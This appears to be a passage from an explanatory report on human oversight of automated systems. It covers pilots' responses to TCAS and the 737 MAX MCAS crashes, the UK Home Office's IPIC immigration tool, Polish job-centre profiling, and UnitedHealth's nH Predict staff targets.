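Pilots in the survey gave 131 answers when asked why they had not followed an advisory. In 45% of the answers, pilots said they had seen the other aircraft or were avoiding it by eye. In another 15%, they said the advisory ended too soon to act on, and in 11%, that the aircraft was close to the ground. Only five pilots cited a contradictory instruction from a controller. This suggests that conflicts between controllers and advisories, as at Überlingen, are no longer the main problem, although the survey cannot show how common that reason was before 2003.

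Seeing the other aircraft is a less reliable reason to ignore TCAS than it seems, because the pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft or may misjudge its path. EUROCONTROL says that pilots must follow a TCAS advisory even when they can see the other aircraft, unless doing so would endanger their own. 50SKYSHADES reports that pilots in the United States have somewhat more leeway.

Ignoring an advisory also rarely leads to disaster. IATA counts only three mid-air collisions among commercial aircraft from 2016 to 2025. In the close encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski examined, pilots who did not respond to an instruction to descend still passed the other aircraft with an average vertical gap of 250 feet, compared with 393 feet for those who complied. The averages come from only nine and five cases, but they illustrate why a pilot who ignores TCAS and lands safely may wrongly conclude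 that the advisory was unnecessary.

### Letting the aircraft fly the manoeuvre

Airbus offers a function that makes following the advisory the default when the autopilot is on, because the aircraft then responds automatically. If the pilots are flying by hand, the function shows them how to move the controls. The aircraft aims for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute greater than TCAS requires, which makes it easier for the crew to confirm that it is responding. In 2017 the function was available on every Airbus model except the A340.

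Automatic compliance could remove many of the delays and weak responses that appear in the radar data. In EUROCONTROL's survey, an automated system was flying the aircraft before 94 of the 159 advisories that pilots did not follow precisely. Some of those pilots had good reasons, so automatic compliance would not always have been right. Airbus also offers a function that reduces the number of advisories. After a traffic advisory, it slows the climb or descent of an aircraft nearing its assigned altitude, so that TCAS is less likely to mistake a normal approach to that altitude for a collision course.

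### Automatic trim on the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019) explains that the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was meant to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors when the nose pointed too high. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle was too high, the aircraft could stall and lose lift, so MCAS lowered the nose.

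It did this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally adjust, or "trim", the stabilizer so that the aircraft flies steadily without constant pressure on the control column. When MCAS moved it too far, the pilots had to pull the column back to keep the nose up. They had four ways to respond:

| Control | What it did | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Control column | Raised the nose | The pilot had to keep pulling, sometimes very hard |
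| Electric trim switches | Moved the stabilizer back by motor | MCAS could move it again about five seconds later |
| Cutout switches | Disconnected the motor and stopped MCAS | The electric trim switches stopped working too |
| Trim wheel | Moved the stabilizer by hand | It was slow, and very hard to turn at high speed |

Pilots who restored the trim with the electric switches before disconnecting the motor could fly on with little effort. If they disconnected the motor first, MCAS could not change the trim any further, but they had to undo its earlier changes by hand.

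### Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS, an automatic trim system that Boeing had not disclosed to pilots, relied solely on a faulty angle-of-attack sensor for data, according to a summary of Indonesian accident investigator KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019). The pilots did not use the cutout switches. They repeatedly used electric trim to raise the nose, but MCAS kept lowering it until they lost control.

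A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft on its previous flight. After MCAS had lowered the nose three times, the copilot said the column was too heavy to hold back. The captain noticed the automatic trim and used the cutout switches, and the copilot trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. *Indonesian aircraft missing off Jakarta*, a pilots' forum thread, quotes this account from the preliminary report. Pilots could therefore physically override MCAS, at least in that crew's conditions, but they had to work out for themselves which system was moving the tail and how to stop it.

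The earlier crew handled the fault successfully, but KNKT found that their report of the defects was incomplete. Nobody fixed the fault before the aircraft flew again, so the next crew faced it too.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots to counter the nose-down movement with electric trim, then if necessary use the cutout switches and the manual wheel. Flight 302, a 737 MAX, crashed on 10 March 2019, four months after the instructions came out, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopia's investigators concluded that its pilots knew of this procedure, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

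Faulty angle-of-attack data again triggered MCAS soon after takeoff. Fear of Landing's *What happened on Ethiopian flight 302* describes how the first activation stopped the climb by moving the stabilizer from 4.6 to 2.1 units, where a lower number means more nose-down trim. About two and a half minutes after takeoff, the first officer called for the cutout switches and the captain agreed, according to AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance*. The next MCAS command had no effect, so the switches had worked.

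However, the pilots had not restored the trim first. The stabilizer was still at only 2.3 units, according to the preliminary report quoted in the forum thread *Ethiopian 737 crashed on way to Kenya, 157 people on-board*. For the next two and a half minutes, they held the column back while the trim drifted slightly further nose-down. Another passage of the report, quoted in *Ethiopian airliner down in Africa*, describes the captain asking the first officer to pull up with him because pulling alone was not enough.

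The crew could not correct the trim with the trim wheel. Air flowing over the tail resists movement of the stabilizer, and the resistance grows with speed. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* reports that the correction would have taken 40 turns of the wheel. The aircraft was accelerating towards 340 knots, and in simulator trials investigators found the wheel "not movable" above 220 knots with the stabilizer that far out of position.

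The pilots switched the motor back on, which restored electric trim but also let MCAS act again. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the aircraft went into its final dive.

### Disagreements over the cause

Investigators agree that MCAS contributed to both accidents but disagree about how much the crews contributed. KNKT listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including the design of MCAS, its certification, the airline's maintenance and the pilots' errors. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), a summary published by Cranfield University, calls Boeing the catalyst but notes that the accident would not have happened without the other factors.

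Investigators disagreed more sharply over flight 302. Ethiopia's investigators focused on MCAS and wrote that the crew had followed the procedure. AIN (2022) reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) rejected that claim. The agency agreed that the unwanted nose-down movements helped cause the crash, but argued that the pilots had used too little electric trim and had failed to disconnect the autothrottle, which controls engine power. In comments reported by FlightGlobal, the NTSB said that enough electric trim would have kept the forces on the control column manageable.

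According to Flightradar24, the NTSB also wanted the report to name a collision with a foreign object and the airline's failure to prepare its crews as causes. When the final report came out without its comments, the agency took the unusual step of publishing them itself (NTSB, 2022). France's investigators, the BEA, accepted the conclusions about MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew, especially in the period before MCAS activated (BEA, 2023).

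National interests may have influenced the dispute, since Boeing is American and the airline is Ethiopian, but they explain the French position less well because France is home to Boeing's main competitor, Airbus. The criticism of the crew therefore deserves attention, but it does not excuse the design. A procedure that works only if pilots restore the trim before cutting the motor is dangerous because they may miss that step, particularly when stall and speed warnings are distracting them. Aviation Week notes that the autothrottle stayed at takeoff power partly because of the same system failures. The fault that triggered MCAS therefore also helped make it harder to override.

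### What Boeing changed

The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to return to service in November 2020. In a 2019 statement on the Lion Air report, Boeing had described changes that made unwanted activations less likely and easier to override:

| Change | Effect for pilots |
|---|---|
| MCAS activates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree | One faulty sensor no longer sets it off |
| It activates only once in response to a wrong reading | Pilots do not have to keep correcting it |
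| Its movement stays within a limit that the column can override | Pilots can keep the nose up without first restoring the trim |
| Boeing revised the manuals and training | Pilots know what the system does and how to respond |

The first change reduces how often pilots have to override MCAS, and the others make overriding it easier. The limit on movement matters most if the sensors agree but are both wrong, because the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column while they work out what has happened. Boeing, which had an interest in restoring confidence, said that the software changes would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident from ever recurring.

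### When pilots should be able to refuse

TCAS and MCAS were both meant to act when pilots might be too slow or mistaken, much as a hospital's hard stop is meant to catch a dangerous prescription. But pilots have much stronger reason to obey TCAS, because it has information about the other aircraft that they would struggle to gather by eye, and it can coordinate two crews who have no time to talk. MCAS, on the 737 MAX, relied on a single sensor, while the pilots could see and feel that the nose was going down when it should not have been.

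Pilots are also not required to follow TCAS in every situation. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or an imminent collision with the ground take priority, and TCAS issues no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet. These exceptions let pilots refuse an instruction that would cause a different accident, without leaving the decision entirely to their judgement of the traffic.

The systems also differ in how they respond when a pilot disagrees. If one crew disobeys TCAS, the current version can change its instructions to suit what that crew is doing. The original MCAS did not adjust to pilots' corrections, so it would keep acting on the same faulty reading however many times a crew raised the nose.

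Finally, overriding MCAS became physically harder as the trim moved further and the aircraft gained speed, while disobeying TCAS takes no more effort at the end of an encounter than at the beginning. Pilots usually need time to work out that an automated system is wrong, and on flight 302 the trim wheel became impossible to turn during that time.

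## Accept and reject buttons in immigration and unemployment offices

Office software can make it more work to reject a recommendation than to accept it. The Home Office, the UK ministry in charge of immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest what its staff should do next about people who may have no right to stay in the country. Officials can accept or reject each suggestion, but they have to give a reason only if they reject it.

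Most of what the public knows about IPIC comes from heavily redacted training manuals that the Home Office released after freedom of information requests. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office*, a complaint the campaign group sent to the UK's data protection regulator in August 2025, goes through the manuals one by one. The group wants the regulator to stop the Home Office from using the tool, so its descriptions of the screens are more reliable than its guesses about how officials respond to them.

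### What IPIC recommends

The Home Office piloted IPIC in 2016 and began using a live version in 2018. The tool picks out people for a particular action by applying fixed conditions, which the Home Office calls business rules, and does not learn from data. An invented example is a rule that selects everyone who holds a valid passport and has no appeal pending. The Home Office keeps the real conditions secret because it believes migrants could use them to make their cases look unimportant.

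The Home Office has disclosed the types of data that IPIC uses. They include a person's name, age, nationality, travel documents, contact details, immigration history, past detention and criminal record. IPIC also uses data from electronic tags, markers of poor health or vulnerability, and "barriers", which are obstacles to removing someone from the country. The list does not show which data affect which recommendations.

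Privacy International pieced together the kinds of action from the manuals and from inspectors' reports:

| Area of work | What IPIC recommends |
|---|---|
| Returns | Steps to prepare a person's removal from the UK |
| EU citizens whose applications to stay after Brexit failed | Redacted; Privacy International thinks detention or removal is likely |
| People who must report regularly to the Home Office | Detention when they report, voluntary departure or an emergency travel document |
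| Digital reporting | Moving a person to reporting online |
| People who have lost contact with the Home Office | A single action, which is redacted |
| Sanctions | Sharing the case with other public bodies, which may charge for medical care or stop benefits |

The Home Office said that IPIC only recommends which case staff should work on next, according to the *Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator that later received the complaint. It denied that IPIC helps to decide whether to grant a visa, release someone on immigration bail or order a removal. Privacy International accepts that this may be strictly true. But a recommendation to detain someone at their next appointment covers what the official should do with a case, as well as which case to work on next.

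### Two paths through the same screen

According to the returns manual, a manager sets up a group of caseworkers and chooses the action they will review. A function called "get next" can then set the order in which cases reach them. Managers can filter the cases by age or nationality, for instance to find passengers for a charter flight to one country.

The caseworker opens a case and sees tabs for personal details, documents, reporting, barriers, harm, family and vulnerability. The manual also instructs the caseworker to look the person up in two other Home Office databases before deciding whether IPIC has picked the right action. After that, the two paths separate:

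| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | None | Choose from a list |
| Written explanation | None | A text box, which may be optional |
| Other systems | Confirm that they are up to date | Update them so that IPIC does not suggest the same action again |
| Time to change the choice | 5 days | 20 days |

Accounts differ on whether staff must write an explanation when they reject a recommendation. Asian Lite (2024), repeating a *Guardian* report, described a compulsory explanation as well as boxes to tick. Privacy International later reported that the returns manual requires only a choice from a list of reasons, and that the text box is optional. The sanctions manual seems to require a written explanation only when no listed reason fits. A rejection could therefore take a few seconds or several minutes, but the Home Office has not published timings.

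Accepting can also create work. The Home Office told the ICO that nothing happens to the person until staff enter the action in its main casework system. In digital reporting, an official who accepts a recommendation still has to set the person up on the new system, which could easily take longer than choosing a reason for rejecting it. The buttons favour acceptance most clearly where somebody else carries out the action, because the official who accepts has nothing more to do.

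Most versions of IPIC offer a third choice, to put the case on hold while the official asks a manager or sends for a file. This gives an official with doubts more time, but it requires a reason, and accepting is the only choice that never requires one.

The time limits are harder to interpret. Privacy International objects that officials have longer to undo a rejection than an acceptance, although a mistaken acceptance can do far more harm to the person concerned. An official who wrongly accepts a removal step and notices on day eight can no longer change her choice in IPIC, though she might still be able to stop the action in the casework system. If she had wrongly rejected the step, she would have another 12 days to change her choice. The limits also vary between versions. In the cases of EU citizens, acceptances and rejections both take effect when the next weekly batch arrives.

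The sanctions manual could discourage rejections more directly, because it tells managers to alert the team responsible for the business rules if "too many cases have been rejected", without giving a number. These alerts are useful because a run of rejections may mean that a rule is faulty. But caseworkers who know about the instruction may worry that their rejections will attract attention, as screeners in Allegheny County did when analysts discussed their overrides every month.

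### What the Home Office says about its reviewers

The Home Office told the ICO that a person reviews every recommendation that could affect a migrant, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones, and that it sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. In 2024 the ICO accepted that IPIC only makes recommendations, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could keep parts of its documents secret and did not test how carefully officials review cases.

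Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* asks what would stop officials with high targets and large backlogs from approving whatever the tool suggests. The Home Office's assurance does not fully answer this, because an office can have a target for finished cases even if it has none for acceptances. There is also little written guidance on how to review a case. In digital reporting, it amounts to checking the personal details and accepting only recommendations that seem appropriate. When reporters asked whether the design favoured acceptance, the Home Office declined to comment.

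The Home Office has not published an acceptance rate for IPIC. It could probably calculate one, since managers can download reports of what their staff did over a week, a month or six months. Without that rate, the manuals are evidence that officials are under pressure to accept recommendations, but not of how much the pressure affects their decisions. Officials may reject a third of the recommendations despite the extra steps, or they may reject almost none.

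The complaint also covers a second tool, which the Home Office used to review whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. It could recommend either keeping the tag or replacing it with a handheld tracker that scans the person's fingerprints several times a day. It could not recommend ending the tracking, much as the American detention tool could no longer recommend release. If a caseworker thought that a person's health justified changing the device, the caseworker was asked on the form to confirm that a senior official had authorised the request.

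The Home Office says it dropped this tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it saved work. Privacy International doubts that the tool was dropped, because a May 2024 letter to a lawyer mentioned a recommendation from such a tool. The date of the review is redacted in the complaint, so the letter may describe a review from before August 2023.

Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* calls IPIC's unequal steps "design nudges" and asks for an order to stop all processing with both tools. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported in August 2025 that the regulator was looking into the complaint, but did not quote the regulator confirming this. In May 2026, Privacy International's page on the case, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools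 in immigration operations*, still listed no outcome.

The ICO does not appear to have announced a decision since. It reprimanded the Home Office in November 2026, but for errors in a border watchlist. A spokesperson quoted in Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors* said only that the regulator was "actively engaging" with the Home Office on immigration. IPIC still seems to be in use, as *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) lists it among the Home Office's current tools.

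### Three profiles in Polish job centres

Poland's system for profiling unemployed people provides better evidence of how officials use a right to disagree. Clerks could overrule it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this. Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz studied the system for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015).

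From 2014, a job centre clerk interviewed each unemployed person and entered the answers to 24 questions into a computer. The questions covered matters such as age, education, health, time out of work and willingness to take a job. The software turned the answers into points and assigned one of three profiles:

| Profile | Whom it was for | What the job centre could offer |
|---|---|---|
| I | People likely to find work with little help | Mainly job offers and some careers advice |
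| II | People who needed more support | The widest choice, including training, internships and subsidised jobs |
| III | People judged to be furthest from work | Mostly special programmes, which many centres did not run |

The profile mattered because it ruled out some kinds of help. A person in the third group generally needed a different profile to get an ordinary training course. The clerk had just spoken to this person and could change the profile if it seemed wrong.

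Clerks changed the automated result in about 0.58% of cases. They said they had little time, feared trouble with their supervisors, or believed the computer was more objective than they were. Only the last of these reasons concerns whether the result was right; the others concern the time and risk involved in changing it.

The 0.58% override rate does not show how many profiles were wrong, or how many the clerks would have assigned differently without the software. It would also exclude any case in which a clerk got the profile she wanted by recording an answer differently, which would have been quicker than an override and left no record of disagreement. Still, the rate is far below those of Kentucky's judges and Allegheny County's supervisors. It is hard to believe that three profiles based on 24 answers suited Polish job seekers so well that experienced clerks would have disagreed only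 once in 170 interviews.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme in June 2018, after a challenge by the country's human rights commissioner. The Tribunal objected that a ministerial regulation, not an act of parliament, set out which data job centres could collect for profiling. The ruling did not depend on how rarely clerks changed a profile. The government abolished the scheme in 2019.

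The Polish case shows that staff can have the right to change a computer's result for years and almost never use it. It can't be used to estimate the missing figure for IPIC, because the working conditions differ. Some Polish managers banned changes, whereas the Home Office says it encourages rejections. Polish clerks also met the people they were assessing, while Home Office caseworkers may see only a file.

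### What five minutes can cost

Lack of time, the first of the clerks' explanations, can make people comply even if no manager objects to overrides. Suppose an official has to finish 60 cases in an eight-hour day, which leaves 8 minutes for each. She correctly identifies one recommendation in ten as wrong. Each rejection takes 5 minutes longer than an acceptance because she has to choose a reason, explain it and correct another database.

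Six rejections a day then cost her an extra 30 minutes. She can stay late, leave about four cases unfinished, or cut every review from 8 minutes to 7.5. She can also reject fewer recommendations:

| Rejections per day | Extra time | Wrong recommendations accepted | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 minutes | 0 | 90% |
| 3 | 15 minutes | 3 | 95% |
| 0 | None | 6 | 100% |

If she settles on three, she saves 15 minutes a day and accepts 15 wrong recommendations in a five-day week. Her manager sees that she works on time and agrees with 95% of the recommendations. Almost all the harm falls on the people whose cases she got wrong, and they don't know that she had doubts.

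She is also unlikely to drop three rejections at random. If the list contains "travel document expired", a rejection for that reason is quick and easy to defend. It takes longer to explain that several facts in a file, none decisive alone, make a person a poor candidate for detention. The paperwork would therefore discourage the rejections that depend most on her judgement and that a fixed rule is least able to replace.

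She would save much more time by not checking at all. If she spends 4 of her 8 minutes on each case looking people up in the other databases, she could save four hours a day by accepting every case based on the IPIC screen alone. She would rarely find a reason to reject a case, so she would rarely have to do the extra paperwork. For an official under that much pressure, the number of cases matters more than the design of the buttons, and a shorter rejection form would change very little.

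These figures are invented, and the real ones could make the problem trivial. If a rejection takes only 20 seconds longer than an acceptance, six rejections add two minutes to the day, and few people would wrongly accept a removal step to save that much time.

### Reasons for both choices

The Home Office has a sensible argument for asking officials to give reasons only for rejections. According to the returns manual, the reasons help it find faults in the rules or the data. A rejection means that the official's decision differs from the rule's result, so somebody should find out which was wrong. An acceptance already has an explanation of sorts, because the person met the rule's conditions. If officials reject one case in ten, this approach avoids 90% of the paperwork.

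Reasons also let managers audit overrides. Without them, a manager could not tell whether an official had spotted an expired document or disliked a policy, or whether she rejected recommendations more readily for some nationalities. But an official could also apply the rules more harshly to one nationality by accepting recommendations she would otherwise have questioned, and she would leave no reasons to audit.

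The records also leave out some of the tool's faults, because they contain only the errors that an official noticed and thought worth the effort of reporting. When rejecting a recommendation takes more work, fewer errors reach the team that maintains the rules, and the rules appear better as a result.

In IPIC, rejecting a recommendation usually spares the person an enforcement step, while accepting it brings one closer. The Home Office therefore collects reasons for leaving people alone but not for acting against them. A man detained at a reporting centre would want to know why someone accepted the recommendation, and he could not learn from "the rule selected him" whether anyone had considered his health.

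Asking officials to explain both acceptances and rejections would remove the difference in effort, but it could take a lot of time. In the example, 5 extra minutes on every case would cut the official's output from 60 cases a day to about 37. A shorter explanation would be more practical. Spending 30 seconds explaining each of her 60 decisions would take half an hour a day, the same as six 5-minute explanations, and she would no longer save time by accepting the recommendation.

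There is little evidence that this would make officials more careful. Sokol's similar proposal for doctors has not been tested, and requiring reasons for only one of the two choices has had discouraging results in Allegheny County and in hospitals. An official with 60 cases to finish could paste "meets criteria" into 54 of them. To prevent this, the form would have to ask for something she could know only by opening the file, such as the date of the latest medical record.

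Managers could instead check a sample of both kinds of decision, which takes no extra time from the official who makes them. The Home Office already does this in the sanctions version of IPIC, where managers sample accepted and rejected cases before they approve a batch. Inspectors reported in 2021 that staff in this area checked 100 cases a month to see whether the business rules were working, and checked again by hand before another department could impose a sanction. Sampling works best if the manager reviews the file before seeing what IPIC recommended, since otherwise the manager may agree with it too.

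The Home Office could also make it easier to disagree, and its border watchlist suggests that this can matter a lot. When it launched a new watchlist system, Helios, in October 2024, officers could no longer get wrong records corrected in real time. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* reports that staff sent 87 correction requests in the first ten days to a team that could no longer act on them. The Home Office had also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the faulty record.

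A year later, the Home Office introduced an online form for reporting errors. By March 2026 officers had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. Officers were reporting at least 40 incidents a day, compared with about 9 a day at the launch. Some of the increase must be a backlog from the year without a working process. The Home Office acknowledged that some staff may not have reported errors before the form existed because they did not know how.

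## Staff targets tied to a prediction at UnitedHealth

The Home Office says it sets no targets for how many recommendations its staff accept. By contrast, Ross and Herman (2023) reported for the health news site STAT that UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, tied a staff target to a prediction. Its subsidiary NaviHealth used software called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. The estimate was not an instruction, but NaviHealth measured its case managers by how closely their patients' stays matched it. Former employees said they could lose their jobs if patients stayed longer than predicted.

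The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay, as long as the patient needs skilled care every day. An insurer saves money if the patient leaves sooner or never goes. The average nursing-home stay cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 in 2022, compared with about $1,907 for 30 days of care at home, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

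### How the software estimates a stay

A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis and other medical problems, then answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software finds similar patients in a database of about 6 million and estimates how long the patient will stay, how much therapy they will need and what help they will need afterwards. For one man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it estimated a stay of 17 days.

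A patient may need a longer or shorter stay than similar patients had. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that people also leave nursing homes because they cannot afford to stay or have poor insurance. NaviHealth's database includes Medicare Advantage members, so some of the stays in it may have ended because an insurer stopped paying. If the company kept adding stays that its own denials had shortened, the estimates would fall over time even if nobody recovered faster. NaviHealth had published no study of the tool's accuracy when STAT investigated.

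Several former employees nevertheless found nH Predict useful and objected only to how managers applied it. They said it had been a guide until UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth in May 2020, after which they had to meet the discharge dates it predicted.

### Who can end coverage

UnitedHealth described the process in a court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), with sworn statements from NaviHealth managers:

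| Person | Power over coverage | Use of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Case manager, usually a nurse or therapist | Can approve more days or refer the case to a medical director, but cannot deny coverage | Helps to set the date of the next review |
| Medical director, a physician | Can deny coverage | None, according to the company |

NaviHealth says that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient, and that nH Predict only helps staff and families plan, for instance by arranging home care in time. By its account, one person can extend a stay, but two are needed to end it. Allegheny County's rule for high-risk families similarly requires an extra approval for the choice that could leave someone without help.

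Former employees told Ross and Herman that most of their requests to extend a stay failed, and that managers questioned whether people who kept asking needed retraining. In 2021, case managers complained that physicians had cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth said it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read every document. The sworn statements and the former employees' accounts may conflict partly because the statements mostly describe current practice, while the former employees had left by 2023.

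An estimate could affect how many patients lost coverage even if medical directors never looked at it, because case managers choose which cases to refer. Suppose 100 patients are due for review, and a medical director denies coverage to half of those referred. If case managers refer 20 patients, 10 lose coverage. If a target leads them to refer 60, 30 could lose coverage, even though the medical director is no stricter. The number would probably be lower than 30, because the extra referrals would include patients with a stronger case for staying.

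Medicare's regulator has said that a prediction alone cannot justify ending a patient's care, and that a clinician must reassess the patient first. Even if a medical director followed that rule in every case, the staff target could still influence which patients came up for a decision.

### From 3% to 1%

According to internal documents, case managers had a target for 2022 of keeping stays within 3% of the days nH Predict estimated. For 2023, the target was less than 1%. Former employees said they could be disciplined or fired for missing it, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth fired her in spring 2023 for missing her goals, including this one. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, so her case does not show that someone could be fired for missing the length-of-stay target alone.

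A 1% limit would be very strict if it applied to each patient. In 2019, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. One percent of that is about 4 hours, and 3% is about 12 hours. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". However, her case came before either target, and her insurer was Security Health Plan, a NaviHealth client, not UnitedHealth.

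The targets applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If nH Predict predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days between them. One patient could therefore stay much longer than predicted if others left early.

A single patient with a serious complication could put a case manager over the group limit. An association of nursing homes told the Senate about a patient whose predicted stay was 13.2 days but whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran 16 days past that. If everyone else left exactly on time, a case manager would need patients with a total of 1,600 predicted days to keep those 16 extra days within a 1% allowance. That is about 96 stays of 16.6 days. The 3% target would have required about 32 stays. One case manager whom Ross and Herman observed had 27 patients at the time.

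A case manager could also miss the target through bad luck. Suppose every patient has an estimate of 16.6 days and the estimates are right on average, but individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of 8 days. A case manager with 27 patients at a time would handle about 50 stays a month, or 600 a year. Over a year the estimates add up to 9,960 days, so the 1% target allows about 100 extra days. Chance alone would typically move the total by almost 200 days in one direction or the other. If the case manager simply let each patient stay as long as necessary, the chance of missing the target would be:

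| Period | 3% target | 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 33% | 44% |
| One year | 6% | 31% |

The standard deviation is invented, but recovery times do vary widely. To be safe, a case manager would have to aim for stays shorter than the estimate, and STAT's account mentions no penalty for that.

The change from 3% to 1% may have been less severe than it looks. The 2023 target counted "short stays", in which patients went home early or quickly returned to hospital, while the 2022 document did not mention them. If NaviHealth had previously left them out, adding them would have made the target easier to meet. It would also have created a perverse incentive, because a patient's return to hospital would help the case manager meet the target. For example, a patient with an estimate of 17 days who went back after 3 would free up 14 days for the case manager's other patients.

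NaviHealth said that the 1% target was based on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. It said a supervisor would look into the reasons if a case manager missed the target. The documents support the claim about patients, since the target was a group total. But they also listed the target among an individual case manager's goals, and a staff presentation tracked case managers' results against it each month. Lynch said supervisors told her personally that she had to stay under 3%, and later under 1%.

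### A penalty that good reasons do not reduce

A screener in Allegheny County who overrides a mandatory screen-in can defend her decision in writing. NaviHealth's target, by contrast, counted only days, so an extension for a patient on intravenous antibiotics used up as much of the allowance as an unnecessary one. A case manager could explain the result to a supervisor afterwards, but this did not change the figure. Case managers therefore had a reason to follow an estimate they knew was wrong, as in the variant of McLaughlin and Spiess's model that penalizes every departure from the recommendation.

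Patients' appeals counted against case managers too. An appeal typically added several days to a stay, and Lynch said a supervisor told her that her patients appealed too often. Another former case manager said she had to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that NaviHealth could start another review. NaviHealth said repeated denials can have ordinary causes, such as the completion of a wheelchair ramp at the patient's home. A case manager under this pressure would have had a reason to discourage appeals, even though they are meant to correct wrongful denials.

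The target had a defensible purpose. Nursing homes have sometimes kept patients longer than necessary because Medicare paid them to, and most people would rather recover at home, where they are also less likely to catch an infection. One former case manager supported using nH Predict for that reason. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also cites research in which Medicare Advantage patients used less of this kind of care than people in traditional Medicare and did as well or better, so a shorter stay is not in itself evidence of harm. But the target gave case managers the same reason to shorten a necessary stay as a wasteful one.

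### What the denial rates measure

UnitedHealth's insurance arm denied 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, according to figures the subcommittee obtained from the company. Patients receive this care after a hospital stay, often in a nursing home or rehabilitation hospital. For nursing homes alone, the denial rate was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. The increase followed NaviHealth's takeover of managing this care for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, but that timing alone does not show that staff were following its software's recommendations.

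However, these are denials of prior authorization, the approval an insurer gives before a patient enters a facility, whereas NaviHealth's targets concerned patients who were already in one. The earliest target STAT found was for 2022, and the denial rate had already risen by half by then.

There was a connection between nH Predict and admissions. From 2019 until May 2023, staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request for nursing-home care to a medical director, according to UnitedHealth Group. The company says medical directors never relied on these reports to deny a request. Even if they did, the software was not the only thing that changed:

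- NaviHealth had its own staff and its own rules. Internal documents required frontline reviewers to send many requests straight to physicians, including most from people who already lived in nursing homes. Employees said physicians usually denied them. NaviHealth rejected that description and said the cases needed a physician's expertise.
- UnitedHealth tested another automated model in early 2021. It sped up reviews and increased denials, which committee minutes put down to evidence that earlier reviewers had missed.

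Denials can also rise without a tool like nH Predict. At Humana, a rival insurer, the denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed the cost of this care. NaviHealth says it does not use nH Predict for these hospitals. The subcommittee did not claim to know the cause at either company, but it called the data troubling whether they reflected predictive technology or human discretion.

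KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* reports more direct evidence from patients and their advocates, who noticed that coverage often ended on the date nH Predict had estimated for discharge. This would be expected if staff were following the tool, but some of these matches would occur even if reviewers judged every patient independently, because the estimate helps determine when staff review a case, and coverage is more likely to end when a case is reviewed. A better test would be whether similar patients' stays moved closer to the estimates when the target fell from 3% to 1%.

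A 2022 review by the inspector general of the US health department found that 13% of the prior authorization requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019 met Medicare's coverage rules. It listed post-acute care among the areas where such mistakes were most likely. The review covered the whole industry, so it does not give an error rate for NaviHealth or its software.

### Lokken v. UnitedHealth

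Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth and NaviHealth in November 2023, in a case named after the late Gene Lokken. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the companies used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care, and disciplined or fired employees who deviated from its estimates. The complaint cites STAT for the 1% target and the discipline, so it does not independently confirm that reporting.

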